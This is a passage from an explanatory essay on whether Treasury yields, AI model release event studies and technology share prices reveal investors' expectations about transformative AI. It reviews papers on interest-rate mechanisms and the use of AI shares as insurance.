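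The formula can distinguish these influences. If investors expect less growth, or think an extreme outcome is less likely, forward yields fall by the same amount whatever period they cover. If investors become more uncertain, forward yields covering longer periods fall more.

Andrews and Farboodi use TIPS to calculate forward yields for periods of one to ten years, starting ten years ahead. Compared with other dates, these yields fell by about 0.098 percentage points around an average release. The fall was similar for short and long periods, so greater uncertainty does not seem to explain it. If lower expected growth explains the whole fall, and γ is 2, investors reduced their forecast of annual growth by 0.049 percentage points per release. If a lower chance of extreme outcomes explains the whole fall, they reduced their estimate of the annual probability of those outcomes by 0.098 percentage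 points per release.

Over 30 releases, these changes add up to 1.47 points less annual growth or a probability 2.93 points lower. Both totals are hard to believe. The first would remove most of the 1.8% growth that Chow and colleagues assume for an economy without transformative AI. The second would require investors to have started with an annual probability of at least 2.93%, since a probability can't fall below zero. Ten-year and thirty-year real yields were both 1.6% at the end of 2022, which implies a forward yield of about 1.6% for the two decades in between. Without a 2.93% risk, it would have been about −1.3%.

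The totals would be less of a problem if news between releases had pushed beliefs the other way. Otherwise, either the model is wrong or the estimated effect is too large. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that the model's assumptions are implausible and discuss several alternatives, including one in which AI enriches people who save much of their income.

### How the conclusion changed after 2025

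The paper's first version, *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, July 2025), was more pessimistic. It suggested that investors took AI's effects on growth seriously, but that recent models might have made them gloomier about the direction of those effects.

By September 2025, Andrews and Farboodi had retitled the paper and were emphasising the median change in yields over 15 release dates in 2023 and 2024. The sample included DeepSeek as well as the four companies in the later version. The fall was statistically significant for thirty-year Treasury bonds (p = 0.038) but not for ten-year bonds (p = 0.150). They did not correct these p-values for testing several yields. The simplified model implied a change of 0.208 points per release in the annual probability of an extreme outcome, about twice the 2026 estimate. The July 2025 version gave 0.132 points, but this was calculated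 from the wrong sample.

The September version also gave a reason not to take the fall at face value. Yields moved no more than usual around releases, but they moved in the same direction unusually often. Andrews and Farboodi wrote that they had expected the opposite. If a release brings important news, yields should move more than usual, but up after some releases and down after others.

The 2025 version of the paper interpreted the fall in yields mainly as a sign that investors expected less growth or saw a lower chance of extreme outcomes. The 2026 version still offers that interpretation, but adds that yields could have fallen while investors became more optimistic about growth, and says the data cannot show which explanation is right. It still claims that investors may take transformative AI seriously, in the paper's broad sense of the term.

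Readers have drawn different conclusions from Andrews and Farboodi's paper on whether markets believe in transformative AI. In September 2025, the blog Marginal Revolution answered the question in the paper's title with "No". PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, a commentary from a large bond investor, cites the paper as evidence that AI news lowers long-term yields. MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI* correctly reports that yields fell but wrongly states that bond prices also fell, when falling yields mean rising prices. *What Does the Market Really Think About AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), the economists' own article for a general audience, describes the result correctly.

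### Open and closed models

All the flagship models in the main 2026 sample are closed, meaning the companies keep the trained models private and sell access to them. Other companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) examines whether yields react the same way to both kinds.

He collected 47 models released between November 2022 and August 2025, 24 closed and 23 open. The open ones include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and models from DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. He used windows of 15 trading days on either side of each release and a regression that estimates separate effects for open and closed releases, while allowing for overlapping windows and the general trend in yields.

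By the end of the window, the yield on thirty-year Treasury bonds had fallen by about 18 basis points around closed releases (p = 0.01) and risen by about 13 around open ones (p = 0.06). The difference of 30 basis points was highly significant. Yields on thirty-year TIPS moved less, falling by 7 to 10 basis points around closed releases and rising by 7 to 9 around open ones. When Björkegren combined all the releases, the effect was close to zero.

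This is a serious problem for the claim that yields respond to AI progress. Open and closed models use similar technology, so if investors cared only about what AI can do, both should push yields in the same direction. Björkegren suggests that investors may care about who benefits from AI, or that open models encourage a wider range of firms to invest and borrow. Either explanation could be true, but his data can't confirm either one.

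Björkegren also divided the releases by how well the model performed, by how far it was behind the best model of the time, and by whether Metaculus forecasts moved earlier or later. None of these consistently explained the changes in yields. The Metaculus result seems to conflict with the 2026 paper's results for faster and slower releases. However, the two samples differ, and mixing open and closed releases could hide a pattern found only among the closed ones. When he looked at closed models alone, yields did fall more around releases that moved the forecast earlier, but the estimate was extremely imprecise.

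The rise around open releases is the less reliable half of his result, because it became hard to distinguish from the normal trend in some of his checks, including one that used median changes. Björkegren also found that his 95% confidence intervals would contain the true value only 91% to 92% of the time, so his p-values are a little too small. Some of the releases he compares are so close together that their effects are almost impossible to separate. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, and Meta released Llama 3.3 the next day. According to his estimates, o1 should have lowered the thirty-year yield by 18 basis points and Llama 3.3 should have raised it by 13 over nearly the same six weeks.

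### Problems that more checks cannot easily solve

The 30 release dates in the 2026 paper provide less information than 30 separate events would, because their windows overlap. Each window includes 30 trading days on either side of a release, or 61 days in all, so the windows total 1,830 days. But the period from the start of the first window to the end of the last has only about 820 trading days, so the average day falls in more than two windows. This leaves few ordinary days for comparison. The regression can separate the releases only if they all have the same effect, and Andrews and Farboodi stress that different models may convey very different news.

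More than half of the dates are also from 2025. In the previous version, Andrews and Farboodi left that year out of their main sample because of the tariff announcements and other changes in US economic policy. They had good reason to add it, since they needed more releases, but bond investors had a lot of other news that year.

Choosing the dates also involves judgement. The 2025 version used the full release of o1 in December 2024, while the 2026 version uses the September preview. The date for Grok 1.5 moved from 28 March to 15 May 2024. These choices are defensible, but with so few events and p-values close to the usual threshold, a few like them could affect whether the result counts as significant.

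Another concern is that the fall starts 10 to 15 trading days (two to three weeks) before a release. METR received GPT-4.5 only a week before its release, and Björkegren notes that a prediction market on GPT-5's release date began to move just four days before the release, although information about the model had been trickling out for months. Leaks could explain an early fall if they reached investors with enough money to move the Treasury market. But yields would also fall early if something else was lowering them and happened to coincide with the releases.

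It is also strange that yields would fall on average over three years. Investors who expect each new model to be better than the last should already have priced that in, so only surprises should move yields, and surprises should go in both directions. As Björkegren points out, a consistent fall means that AI must have kept surprising investors in the same way. This is possible, but forecasters on Metaculus moved their dates later around 13 of the 30 releases. Thirty falls of ten basis points would also add up to three percentage points. Since yields rose over the period, other factors would have had to raise them by more than that.

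Finally, yields fell when theory had led people to expect a rise. Andrews told MIT Sloan that he had thought the study might find rising growth expectations, if it found anything, and that the fall in yields was very surprising. A rise would have counted as evidence that investors take AI seriously, and Andrews and Farboodi draw the same conclusion from a fall. This is legitimate, because their tests allow for changes in either direction, but a result that nobody predicted needs more confirmation than one that theory predicted. Even a real fall of ten basis points would show only that investors had changed their minds about something, not how likely they thought transformative AI was before or after the release.

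## Whether expected AI progress should raise or lower interest rates

Treasury yields have tended to fall around major AI model releases, although the Ramsey rule implies that news of faster growth should raise them. Either the fall has little to do with AI, or the rule leaves out something important. If the prospect of transformative AI can lower real interest rates, the low yields of early 2023 do not show that investors had ruled it out, and higher yields since then do not show that they now expect it.

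In its simplest form, the rule assumes that AI affects everyone equally, that people know how fast their consumption will grow, and that they save only to consume later. Dropping these assumptions introduces some effects that raise interest rates and others that lower them. The size of these effects matters as much as their direction, because one that could offset the impact on rates of an extra half point of growth may be far too small to offset the impact of 30% growth.

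### Saving because the future is uncertain

To estimate the effect of precautionary saving, suppose annual growth follows a bell curve with mean g and standard deviation σ (sigma), which measures how far growth usually strays from its mean. Leaving out the risk of death, the real interest rate is then

r = ρ + γg − ½γ²σ²

An example with γ = 2 shows where the last term comes from. An even chance of growing by 12% or shrinking by 8% has the same average as certain growth of 2%. With certain growth, an extra dollar next year is worth about 4% less to you than a dollar today. With the gamble, it is worth 21% less in the good case and 17% more in the bad case, which averages to only 2% less. You would therefore accept an interest rate about two points lower with the gamble.

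The formula gives the same answer. With σ at 10%, the last term is ½ × 4 × 0.01, or two percentage points. With σ at 2%, closer to the normal variation in a rich country's consumption, the term is only 0.08 percentage points.

AI could plausibly create enough uncertainty to offset the effect of a small rise in expected growth on interest rates. With γ at 2, raising σ from 2% to just over 10% would offset one extra percentage point of expected growth. But offsetting a jump in expected growth from 2% to 30% would require a σ of about 53%. Consumption would then fall by more than a fifth in about one year out of six, despite growing by 30% on average.

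Uncertainty about the long-run growth rate mainly lowers the yields on long bonds. If investors' estimate of average growth has a standard deviation of one percentage point, the thirty-year yield falls by 0.6 points and the one-year yield by 0.02. Forward yields did not show this pattern around AI model releases.

Under the bell curve, good and bad surprises are also equally likely, whereas much of the uncertainty about AI is over how much richer it will make people. Suppose there is an even chance that growth over the next ten years will be 2% or 30% a year. With impatience at 1% and γ at 2, the ten-year real rate is about 12%. This is much lower than the 33% it would be if growth were certain to be 16%, the average of the two, but far above the 5% it would be if growth were certain to be 2%. Uncertainty about AI can push the rate below what it would be without AI only if savers think AI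 might make them poorer than they would otherwise have been.

Precautionary saving may be stronger than the formula suggests. According to *Short-horizon Duesenberry Equilibrium* (2026), consumption growth of about 2.3% should produce a real rate of around 3.2%, but short-term real rates since the Second World War have averaged between 1% and 2%. Economists call this the risk-free rate puzzle, and a correction of 0.08 points explains little of the gap. In the paper's model, differences in people's impatience amplify precautionary saving enough to close it.

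### When AI's gains go to other people

Someone can expect AI to double the size of the economy and still expect to lose their job. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models an economy in which ordinary households receive only part of total consumption and the owners of private AI companies receive the rest. Households can buy shares in listed AI companies, but many of the gains go to companies they can't invest in, so they can't fully insure against losing their wages.

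Suppose total consumption doubles, but households' share of it falls from 70% to 30%. For every $100 the economy originally consumed, households' consumption falls from $70 to $60. If γ is 2, an extra dollar is then worth 36% more to them than before. If they expect this, they will save more and accept a lower interest rate, even though the economy is growing quickly.

In Caleb Maresca's 2026 model, this effect is strong enough that the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11%, according to the abstract reprinted by Marginal Revolution. The equity premium, the extra return that investors expect from shares compared with safe assets, rises from 6% to over 20%. Yields fall slightly at every maturity, even if people adopt AI very quickly. In a passage quoted by The Breakdown, Maresca explains that workers who can't invest in risky assets save more "in a desperate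 bid to preserve purchasing power".

If safe loans cost almost nothing and shares return over 20%, anyone who can borrow from the workers has a strong reason to do so and buy more shares. This borrowing should push the safe rate back up. The rate can stay low only if shares are risky enough to deter borrowers, or if lenders limit how much they can borrow. The effect also depends on how many workers own no shares, since many already own some through their pensions.

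Research on inequality makes the basic effect more believable. *Wealth Inequality, Labor Market Arrangements and the Secular Decline in the Real Interest Rate* (Donaldson, Kim and Mehra, 2025) finds that precautionary saving can lower real returns and create an apparent shortage of safe assets, even if the supply has not changed. *Wealth Inequality and Safe Asset Demand* (Ding and Jiang, 2026) finds that a high enough risk of extreme poverty makes assets that are protected from personal misfortune almost infinitely valuable. Neither result depends on AI, but a technology that could make most people's work worthless would create this kind of risk.

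PIMCO uses the same mechanism to explain why AI might differ from the technology boom of the late 1990s, when faster productivity growth coincided with higher estimates of the neutral interest rate. That boom raised incomes broadly, whereas PIMCO thinks current share prices suggest that AI will mostly benefit a smaller group of capital owners. Share prices are weak evidence for this, since they also depend on discount rates. If it holds up, Björkegren's finding of different reactions to open and closed models would fit the theory better, because closed models probably leave more of the profits with a few companies.

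If unequal gains are lowering yields, workers in the jobs most exposed to AI should be saving more than other people. The expected return on shares should also rise relative to the yield on safe bonds.

### When the rich save more

AI could also lower interest rates through the people it makes rich. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, describes an economy in which AI does work that people used to do, so more of the economy's income goes to the owners of capital. Workers spend everything they earn. Owners value wealth for its own sake, so they save more as they get richer. The interest rate is

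r = ρ − θc + growth of c

where c is the owners' consumption and θ (theta) measures how much they value wealth itself. In the long run, consumption in the model stops growing, and the owners live off the return on their wealth W, so c = rW. Substituting this into the first equation gives

r = ρ/(1 + θW)

Suppose impatience is 4% and θW is 1. The interest rate is then 2%. If AI triples the owners' wealth, θW becomes 3 and the rate falls to 1%.

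However, rates rise before they fall. To build the AI capital, owners have to consume less and invest heavily. Their consumption then grows quickly from its low starting point, which raises the interest rate. This stage also requires a temporary bubble, in which investors overestimate the return on AI capital for long enough to build a large stock of it. If they discover their mistake too early, investment collapses and the economy returns to where it started. Once the stock is large enough, the discovery still lowers share prices, but the data centres remain and the long-run interest rate is lower.

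Bonds of different maturities could therefore move in opposite directions. Suppose investors had expected short-term real rates to stay at 2%, but now expect 4% for five years and 1% for the following twenty-five. Ignoring the term premium, the five-year yield rises from 2% to 4%, while the thirty-year yield falls from 2% to 1.5%. Someone who looked only at the thirty-year bond might conclude that investors had become more pessimistic about AI.

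Caballero's numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast. The owners in his model save by holding capital in general and have no special preference for safe assets, so long-run returns fall on shares as well as bonds. In Maresca's 2026 model, by contrast, safe yields fall and the expected return on shares rises.

### Building AI takes capital now

The early rise in Caballero's model comes from investment, and investment can raise interest rates even if no one is thinking about transformative AI. If a company expects a data centre to return 12% a year, it will borrow at 6%. When many companies do this, they compete with governments and home buyers for the same savings, and interest rates rise until some borrowers drop out.

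The May 2026 version of Caballero's paper cites an estimate that data centres planned or announced in the US, including their power supply and equipment, will cost $8.2 trillion between 2026 and 2032, or about 2.8% of GDP a year. That is a larger share of GDP than was spent on building the railways (2.4% a year), the interstate highways (1.6%) or electrification (1.1%).

Other influences can hide AI's effect on interest rates. Horwich (2026), in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, concludes that data-centre investment is pushing rates up but that weaker housing investment is offsetting it for now. People whose shares have risen are also spending more, which pushes rates up further. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI increases the demand for capital and raises its return, while longer lives lead people to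 save more for retirement and lower the real interest rate. If both happen at once, it is hard to infer either effect from the total change in rates.

Silicon Continent's *r without g* points out that savings move between countries. An AI boom in the US could therefore raise interest rates in Europe even if Europe adopted little AI and grew no faster. To test whether a rise in real yields comes from global investment demand, researchers can check whether yields also rose in countries with little AI investment of their own.

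But such a rise would be poor evidence of short timelines. Companies will borrow to build data centres if they expect ordinary profits from selling AI services, and the pressure on rates should ease once they stop building.

Policymakers who disagree about AI and interest rates are sometimes talking about different rates. Christensen and Rudebusch quote a Federal Reserve official whose estimate of the neutral real rate rose modestly because of higher productivity. They contrast this with the view of Kevin Warsh and Stephen Miran, who argue that AI will lower production costs, and therefore inflation, however strong demand is. Lower inflation would be a good reason for lower nominal rates, but it does not by itself lower real yields.

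### Competing to own a share of AI

If AI takes over most work, people may need to own part of it to have an income. In Maresca's earlier model, from *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), the fear of being left without an income pushes interest rates up. The model assumes that transformative AI replaces all human labour when it arrives, and that households receive the income from AI labour in proportion to the capital they own at that moment. A household with 10% more capital than average gets 10% more of this income than average.

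The total amount of AI labour is fixed, so one household can get more only if others get less. Each household saves as much as it can to get a larger share, but because they all do the same, no household's share grows. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma.

More saving would normally lower interest rates. Here it lowers the return on capital, because capital becomes more plentiful, but the interest rate on bonds stays high. Owning a machine brings both the income it produces and a claim on future AI labour, whereas owning a bond brings only interest. Roughly,

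interest rate = return on capital + p × V

where p is the chance that AI arrives next year, and V is the value of the AI labour that each dollar of capital would then secure. Suppose capital returns 3%, p is 3% and V is $2. The interest rate has to be about 9%. At anything less, households would borrow as much as they could to buy capital. If extra saving then lowers the return on capital to 1%, bonds still have to pay about 7%.

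Maresca calculates interest rates for two sets of beliefs about when transformative AI will arrive, one based on Ajeya Cotra's forecasts and one on Metaculus. In these calculations, growth rises to 30% after transformative AI arrives.

| Beliefs about arrival | 1-year rate without competition | 1-year rate with competition | 30-year rate without competition | 30-year rate with competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
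| Cotra | 3.05% | 9.85% | 7.21% | 12.22% |
| Metaculus | 3.07% | 16.34% | 5.66% | 12.47% |

The prospect of growth alone hardly changes the one-year interest rate, because AI is unlikely to arrive within a year. Competition more than triples the rate, because even a small chance of arrival matters when a household's income for the rest of its life depends on what it owns the day AI arrives.

These numbers are hard to take literally. Households in the model initially save about 80% of output, which Maresca admits is extreme. The result also depends on bonds not counting towards a household's share of AI labour, so someone who borrows $100,000 to buy capital gets a larger share without being any richer. If bonds counted as much as capital, they would not have to offer a higher return than capital, and the extra saving would lower both returns.

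Maresca's two models assume similar fears about AI but reach opposite conclusions, mainly because they make different assumptions about what worried people can buy. If workers can buy capital, they compete for it, and bonds have to offer high yields to attract buyers. If they can buy only safe assets, their savings push safe yields down. Maresca told readers of the second paper that the two "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities", according to The Breakdown. Most real savers can buy shares in listed companies but not in most private AI companies, so their situation is somewhere between these two cases.

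### Faster growth could make government debt safer

A Treasury bond is also a claim on future taxes. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth would make this claim more valuable, so good news about AI should lower nominal Treasury yields.

The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares budget forecasts for Congress, estimates that if productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points lower for ten years, the government loses $572 billion in revenue but saves only $43 billion in mandatory spending, which includes Social Security and Medicare. Tax revenue grows slightly faster than the economy because rising incomes push people into higher tax brackets, while the cost of Medicare depends mostly on how many people turn 65.

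Faster growth has the opposite effect. Kung and colleagues estimate that an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion, and an extra 0.5 points would raise it by $6.5 trillion. In the second case, debt would reach 124% of GDP by 2055 instead of 172%. The abstract of their working paper, which Lewis (2026) reprinted in *Money Supplies*, puts the gain from 0.1 points at 4.2% of the debt's market value, enough to lower nominal yields by 71 basis points.

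This argument is consistent with the Ramsey rule. The calculation already includes a rise in real interest rates with growth, roughly one for one in the long run, and without that rise the $1.3 trillion gain would be $2.5 trillion. Yields fall anyway because investors expect less inflation, demand a smaller term premium and will pay more for the convenience of holding Treasury bonds. Almost two-fifths of the fall comes from lower expected inflation, which would not affect real yields.

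Uncertainty about growth also helps bondholders in this model, because they gain more from faster growth than they lose from slower growth. An extra percentage point of growth raises the value of the debt by 108%, while one point less lowers it by 87%.

The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is doubtful. If 0.1 points of growth lowers yields by about 70 basis points, half a point would lower them by about 3.5 percentage points, which would have taken the ten-year yield from 5% in September 2026 to 1.5%. The post also gives 101 basis points for the same 0.1 points of growth. Much of the uncertainty comes from the distant future. The CBO projects government deficits before interest with a present value of $12.5 trillion over the next thirty years, so the debt's entire market value of about $32 trillion depends on what happens after 2055.

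Congress could also give the money away. As Kung and colleagues note, the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a few years. PIMCO adds that the government might have to spend more on household support. If AI replaced many workers, it could increase that spending and reduce revenue from wage taxes.

If this mechanism is at work, Treasury yields should fall relative to yields on the safest corporate bonds, and breakeven inflation and the term premium should fall too. PIMCO estimates that the term premium accounts for about half of the fall in yields around model releases. This is consistent with the mechanism, but a general rise in demand for safe assets could have the same effect.

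### Growth that makes money more useful

In a post that Marginal Revolution carried in January 2025, Nicholas Decker argues that whether an extra dollar is worth less to richer people depends on the kind of growth. Televisions, for example, have become both cheaper and much better. He thinks that if AI improves what money can buy without changing prices, a future dollar will bring more satisfaction than a dollar today, so people should save more and interest rates should fall.

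Whether better versions of existing goods make a dollar more valuable depends on γ. Suppose the goods you buy become twice as good at the same price. Each dollar now buys twice as much quality, but you already have twice as much as before, so you value additional quality less. If γ is 1, the two effects cancel out. If γ is 0.5, a dollar becomes 41% more valuable and Decker is right. If γ is 2, a dollar becomes half as valuable and the Ramsey rule still gives the right sign. Since the usual estimates of γ range from 0.5 to 5, such improvements are more likely to raise interest rates than lower them.

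The objection is much stronger for entirely new goods, such as treatments that greatly extend life. If investors expect these to be expensive, they have good reason to save. People who expect to benefit from AI would then save more, whereas unequal gains would lead those who expect to lose to save more.

### Which effects survive extreme growth or extinction

The table compares the mechanisms with the basic effect of widely shared growth. The effects refer to real yields unless stated otherwise.

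| Mechanism | Effect on yields | When it matters most | What would distinguish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely shared growth | Up | Bonds that mature after growth speeds up | Households save less and borrow more |
| Precautionary saving | Down | Long maturities | Longer-horizon forward yields fall most |
| Unequal gains | Down | As soon as workers expect to lose | Exposed workers save more, and the equity premium rises |
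| Saving by wealthy owners | Up, then down | Up during the investment boom, down afterwards | Short yields rise while long yields fall |
| Investment demand | Up | While companies are building | Yields rise even in countries with little AI |
| Competition to own AI | Up | When AI could arrive soon | Saving and interest rates rise together, and bonds pay more than new capital earns |
| Safer public finances | Down, especially nominal yields | Long maturities | Treasury yields fall relative to the safest corporate bonds |
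| New kinds of goods | Down | Bonds that mature once the goods exist | People who expect to gain from AI save more |

Modest AI progress could either raise or lower interest rates. With γ at 1, an extra half point of growth would raise the real rate by half a point, but several of the effects in the table could easily outweigh that. Yields could therefore fall slightly whether investors became more or less optimistic about AI.

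Most of the effects that lower yields are limited in size. In Caballero's long-run equation, the owners' wish to save can lower the interest rate only from ρ to zero, a drop of a few percentage points. Safer public finances can't lower yields by more than investors now charge for inflation and risk. Neither could offset the 28-point rise that Chow and colleagues' example implies for growth of 30%.

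Unequal gains could still keep yields low, but only if almost everyone except the owners of AI missed out. At the 11% growth in Maresca's 2026 model, the economy is 2.8 times as large after ten years, so workers become poorer only if their share of it falls by almost two-thirds. At 30% growth, their share would have to fall by 93%. Governments would have to allow that fall, and the owners would have to be unable or unwilling to borrow against their future wealth. New goods could also keep yields low, if people wanted them enough to keep valuing extra money highly after becoming many times richer.

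The low yields of early 2023 are good evidence that investors did not confidently expect AI to cause explosive growth that would make most people rich. They are weaker evidence that investors did not expect AI to enrich a small group and leave everyone else worse off.

These mechanisms can only make money more valuable in futures where humanity survives, because people have no reason to save for a future in which it is extinct. They could still offset the effect of a moderate extinction risk on interest rates. Suppose investors see a 20% chance that humanity will be extinct within thirty years. With γ at 2, the thirty-year yield would stay the same if they also expected that, should humanity survive, AI would leave them about 11% poorer than they would otherwise have been. For a 50% chance of extinction, the figure is 29%.

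## What technology share prices can and cannot show

Shareholders seem to expect far more from AI than bondholders do. Anthropic raised a record $93.5 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, and its market value briefly reached $2 trillion, according to the Boursorama article *Les fluctuations brutales du marché de l'IA en novembre*. A year earlier, Nvidia had become the first company worth more than $5 trillion, according to Mint's *S&P 500 is on track for its worst November performance since 2008* (2025). A commenter on the 2023 appendix by Chow and colleagues had put Nvidia's value at $400 billion.

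The rest of the stock market is expensive too. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 cost about 94 times its annual dividends in May 2026. That is a dividend yield of 1.06%, when thirty-year TIPS paid a real yield of 2.7%. Most investors who bought at that price must have expected dividends to grow for a long time.

Companies are also investing heavily in AI. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and are forecast to invest $755 billion in 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), counts such investment as evidence about AI's future because the people making these decisions are well informed and have a lot to lose. The same could be true of professional investors who study AI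 companies.

All this is good evidence that investors expect AI to be a very large business. It doesn't follow that they have short timelines.

### Why high share prices need not mean short timelines

Chow and colleagues gave four reasons in 2023 for not using share prices to forecast AI timelines. The most important, in their view, is that shares become worthless if AI causes extinction. If investors think AI is equally likely to double a company's value or to kill everyone, its share price will be the same as if they expected AI to have no effect.

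The companies that develop transformative AI might not keep the profits. OpenAI promised to cap its investors' profits, and other companies might agree to give away part of any enormous gains. Chow and colleagues thought it extremely plausible that a government would try to take over a company with truly transformative technology.

Their third reason was that the winners might not be listed. If investors had expected OpenAI to build transformative AI within a year, no stock index would have shown it, because OpenAI's shares did not trade publicly. Anthropic's listing makes this less of a problem than it was in 2023, but some of the winners may not exist yet. Someone who correctly predicted in 1995 that web search would be hugely profitable could not have bought shares in Google, which did not exist until 1998, and might have lost money on the search companies that were already around.

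Finally, faster growth raises both profits and the rate at which investors discount them, so its net effect on share prices is unclear.

### What comparisons between companies show

A commenter on the appendix by Chow and colleagues suggested avoiding some of these problems by comparing chipmakers' shares with the rest of the market. Most large chipmakers are publicly traded, and new private competitors would struggle to replace them. Chipmakers also tend to benefit whenever people expect more demand for computing.

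Suppose investors expect AI to quadruple a chipmaker's profits and double other companies' profits. They also double their discount rate and see a 20% chance of extinction. The chipmaker's share price rises by 60% and other share prices fall by 20%, so the chipmaker's price doubles relative to the market. This relative price would double whatever the discount rate or the chance of extinction, since these affect all share prices equally.

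This makes the comparison easier to interpret but removes most of the information about timelines. Nvidia would become just as expensive relative to the market if AI doubled the company's profits and did nothing for the rest of the economy. Another commenter pointed out that we also have no baseline, because we don't know what Nvidia would be worth if nobody expected advanced AI.

Research on individual companies has the same limitation. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites two examples. Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) found that investors pay more for companies with greater exposure to generative AI. Babina and colleagues (2024) found that companies that invested more in AI had higher sales, employment and market values, with AI-related growth concentrated among larger companies. These results suggest that investors distinguish between likely winners and losers,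 but they would make sense even if AI were no more important than earlier office software.

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) measures a company's exposure to AI by how its share price moves with growth in the use of AI models. The usage data come from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. Exposure is most positive in retail and most negative in health and non-durable goods, so investors' views about AI seem to affect the share prices of many companies that don't build it.

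### How faster growth affects the whole market

The effect of faster growth on the market as a whole depends on γ, which also measures how unwilling people are to shift consumption between years. When γ is higher, interest rates rise more with growth.

To see what this does to share prices, suppose companies pay their shareholders D this year and the payments grow at a rate g forever. Growth offsets part of the discount that investors apply to later payments, so the shares are worth

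P = D/(r − g)

If payments grow as fast as the economy and we ignore risk, the Ramsey rule gives r = ρ + γg. Substituting this into the first equation gives

P = D/(ρ + (γ − 1)g)

Faster growth raises share prices if γ is below 1, because profit growth then rises by more than the discount rate, and lowers them if γ is above 1. The table shows the price of shares that pay $1 a year, with impatience at 4%.

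| γ | Growth of 2% | Growth of 4% | Growth of 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $33 | $50 | $200 |
| 1 | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| 2 | $17 | $12.50 | $9 |

Estimates of γ fall on both sides of 1, so we can't be sure whether good news about growth should make the stock market rise or fall. Chow and colleagues reach the same conclusion. Growth lowers share prices when the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which is 1/γ, is below 1, but their appendix mistakenly says above 1.

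In the middle row of the table, where γ is 1, a company whose shareholders always receive 1% of the economy's income is worth a quarter of the economy's annual income, whether the economy grows at 2% or 30%. Its price rises only if investors expect it to receive a larger share of that income. High prices for AI companies may therefore reflect how much of the economy's income investors expect these companies to receive more than how fast they expect the economy to grow.

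### AI shares as insurance against AI

Investors might also buy AI shares because they fear AI. In *Hedging the Singularity*, by Andrew Chen of the Federal Reserve Board, households use listed AI shares as partial insurance against losing their wages.

In the model, there is a small chance each year of a "singularity", a sudden jump in what AI can do. In the main example, a singularity raises the economy's total consumption by 50%, but most of the gains go to the owners of private AI companies. Ordinary households' share of consumption halves, so they consume 25% less than before.

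Chen sets γ at 4, so households strongly dislike losses, and an extra dollar is worth about 3.2 times as much to them after the singularity as before it. The listed AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%. Because total dividends also grow by half, AI companies pay 3.2 times as much in dividends as before, while other companies pay only 1.2 times as much. Households will therefore pay a high price for AI shares, because these pay out the most when households most need the money.

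The table shows how many times their annual dividends the two kinds of shares cost.

| Annual chance of a singularity | Chance that it causes extinction | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

Extinction makes the insurance less valuable because nobody survives to collect the money.

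Higher expected profits explain very little of the price of AI shares in this model. If households kept their original share of consumption, a singularity would make them 50% richer, and an extra dollar would be worth a fifth as much to them. With a 1% annual chance of a singularity and the same dividends, AI shares would cost about 9.1 times their dividends instead of 26.5, and other shares would cost 8.8 times theirs.

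As with other insurance, households that buy AI shares accept a lower average return. With a 1% chance of a singularity and no extinction risk, AI shares return about 7.3% a year on average, and other shares 9.9%. AI shares are overpriced for households that care only about profit, but they make sense for those worried about losing their income.

If this theory is right, high AI share prices are evidence that investors take transformative AI seriously, though not that they are optimistic about it. A 1% annual chance of its arrival adds up to 26% over thirty years. But prices would also depend on expected government policy. In a more extreme version of the theory, the economy grows tenfold while households' share of consumption falls by 95%, so their consumption halves. Households then want AI shares as insurance so much that no finite price would balance supply and demand. If the government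 took 30% of the private owners' consumption, wasted about a quarter of that and gave the rest to households, households would consume 3.5 times as much as before the singularity and have much less need for insurance. A credible promise of redistribution could therefore lower AI share prices without changing anyone's timelines.

The theory depends on worried households setting the price of AI shares. But wealthy people own a disproportionate part of the stock market, and many of them would probably gain from an AI boom. An extra dollar would be worth less to them in the boom, which would make AI shares less attractive to them. In Caleb Maresca's 2026 model, described by Marginal Revolution, workers also fear AI but can't buy risky assets, and the expected return on shares rises instead of falling.

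There is little evidence for the insurance theory yet. Chen notes that the Nasdaq, a stock index with many technology companies, has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but part of this difference reflects faster earnings growth, and both indexes contain AI companies. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, the shares most exposed to AI beat the least exposed by 0.6 percentage points a week, whereas insurance should do worse than other investments in years without a disaster. However, AI shares could also do well for a while if more people started to want insurance.

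AI agents wrote most of *Hedging the Singularity* from Chen's outline. Chen acknowledges that one proposition, about when households would choose to block AI development, is incorrect as written, but the valuations in the table follow from the model's assumptions.

### What AI investment implies about growth

Wachter and Wachter use companies' spending on AI to estimate how productive managers expect it to be. To maximize profit, a company should keep buying equipment until the next dollar's worth earns just enough to cover its costs. In their model, AI companies will therefore want twice as much equipment if AI becomes twice as productive.

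Wachter and Wachter assume that AI equipment lasts about four years, so a quarter of it needs replacing each year. If the five companies' investment of $155 billion in 2022 only replaced what wore out, they owned about $620 billion of equipment. Wachter and Wachter expect these companies to invest $2.45 trillion from 2024 to 2027. After replacements, this would raise their stock of equipment to about $1.67 trillion, 2.7 times the original amount. The spending therefore makes sense if AI has become 2.7 times as productive.

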